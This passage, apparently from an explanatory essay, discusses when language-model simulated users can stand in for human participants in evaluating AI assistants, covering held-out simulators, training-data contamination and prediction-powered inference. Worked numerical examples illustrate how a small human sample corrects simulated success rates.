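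The company can also keep one simulator out of training and selection and use it only for the final evaluation. This stops helping if the company changes the design whenever the final score is disappointing. The held-out simulator also can't reveal flaws it shares with the others. In Suh and colleagues' study, an improvement appeared even in tests with a different simulated user, but people didn't notice it.

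To find designs whose benefits appear late, the company has to include some rejected designs in the trial with people. In the example, it rejected 65 designs, two of them good. If it picks 10 of these at random, it has a 29% chance of including at least one of the good ones. This is a poor way to find a particular design, but over many rounds it will show how often the simulator leads the company to reject a good one.

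A more targeted method is to run each design twice in simulation, once with people's existing habits and once with the habits its designer hopes they will form. If the new habits raise the score a lot, as they do for version B, that is a good reason to try the design with people. The designer may be wrong about which habits people will form, so the trial has to last long enough to find out.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulation to choose what to study, along with the final results from people. Others could then judge how far to trust simulated rankings of designs. The reports would be most useful if they included some designs that did badly in simulation.

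### When can simulated answers replace people's?

Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis derived from a theory. They consider unadjusted simulations useful for many exploratory tasks. For confirmatory research, they object to the common argument that if simulated and human results match in one setting, researchers can rely on simulation alone in a related one. A researcher who wants to replace human participants entirely would have to meet two conditions, which they take from Ludwig and colleagues.

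One condition for drawing conclusions about real people is that the language model hasn't been trained on the kind of task being studied. A model that has read a task and its published results may match people on that task but not on a new one. This is a serious worry with public benchmarks such as τ-bench, because the companies behind the largest models typically don't release the training data researchers would need to check. In a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, only one compared the models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

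A researcher who can list every task of interest can avoid this problem. Manning and Horton, whose work Hullman and colleagues describe, collected human results for a random sample of such a list and split the sample in two. They used one part to find the prompts that best predicted people's behaviour and the other to measure how accurate the predictions were. That accuracy holds for the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the tasks, but not for tasks outside the list.

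The other condition is that the simulated user's errors are unrelated to what the study compares. When a study compares two agents, the simulated user has to be wrong by the same amount with both for the errors to cancel out.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis that used them in place of human labels gave an estimate off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

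An overall score for realism has the same weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* proposes the User-Sim Index as a check on simulated users before researchers rely on them. It averages six measures of how similar simulated users are to people: their writing style, how they share information, ask for clarification, react to errors and rate the agent, and how often the agent succeeds with them. People scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with other people, and the best simulated user, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The one based on GPT-4o scored only 71.2, but the agent's success rates with it were at least as close to those with people. The study also had people use only one agent, so no part of the index measures whether the simulated users' errors would be the same with another agent.

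To show that the errors are the same for both agents, a researcher would need results from people working with each agent. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that a researcher who could be confident of this would no longer need the simulation.

### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

If researchers can't assume that a simulator's errors cancel out, they can measure them. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large simulated sample with a small set of tasks that both people and simulated users have done. In its simplest form,

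estimate = simulated mean on all tasks + mean of (human − simulated) on the paired tasks.

Suppose simulated users succeed with an assistant on 80% of 10,000 tasks. The company picks 200 of these at random and has people do them too. People succeed on 68% of the 200, while the simulated users had succeeded on 78%. The estimate for people on all the tasks is

0.80 + (0.68 − 0.78) = 0.70.

This estimate is 2 points higher than people's average because the simulated users scored 2 points lower on these 200 tasks than on the full set. The sample was apparently a little harder than average, and the formula adjusts for that.

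The standard error shows how much the simulation has helped. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, it is

√(0.4² / 200 + 0.4² / 10,000) ≈ 0.029,

where the second 0.4 is the standard deviation of a result that is a success 80% of the time. Using only the 200 human results gives √(0.68 × 0.32 / 200), or about 0.033. The 10,000 simulated tasks have therefore improved the precision by about as much as having people do another 67 tasks. At an invented price of $5 for each human task and 5 cents for each simulated one, the simulation would cost $500 and save $335.

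The simulator in this example is a decent one, since these figures imply that its outcomes match people's on 83% of the paired tasks. If its successes were unrelated to people's, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.62, the standard error would rise to 0.044, and the company would have done better to ignore the simulation.

A refined version of the method prevents this by adjusting how much weight the simulation gets:

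estimate = human mean − λ × (simulated mean on paired tasks − simulated mean on all tasks).

When λ is 1, this is the same as the simple formula, and when λ is 0, it uses only the human results. The researcher chooses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. In the example, that λ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 0.693 with a standard error of 0.027.

Gains in published work have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predictions by a language model to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. In another study, which used two large social surveys and 100 human responses, the gain was at most 14%. Better models might help, but people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how well any model can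 predict their answers. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the errors reliably would be just as happy using those data alone.

The method requires that the paired tasks be a random sample of all the tasks, or at least that the researcher know how likely each task was to be picked. The simulator also must not have been trained on the paired results. The correction applies only to the agent used in the paired tasks. A company that has measured a 10-point error with version A can't subtract 10 points from version B's simulated score. It needs people to do tasks with B as well. With 200 paired tasks for each version and the same standard errors as above, the difference between the versions would have a margin of error of about 8 points. That would be small enough to detect the 15-point total effect, but too large to establish the 5-point loss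 on the day B replaces A.

The corrected estimate also depends on when people do the paired tasks. If they do them on their first day with B, the estimate describes first-day users, however many simulated conversations the company adds. To estimate how well B works for people who are used to it, the company has to collect paired results from people who have used it for a month.
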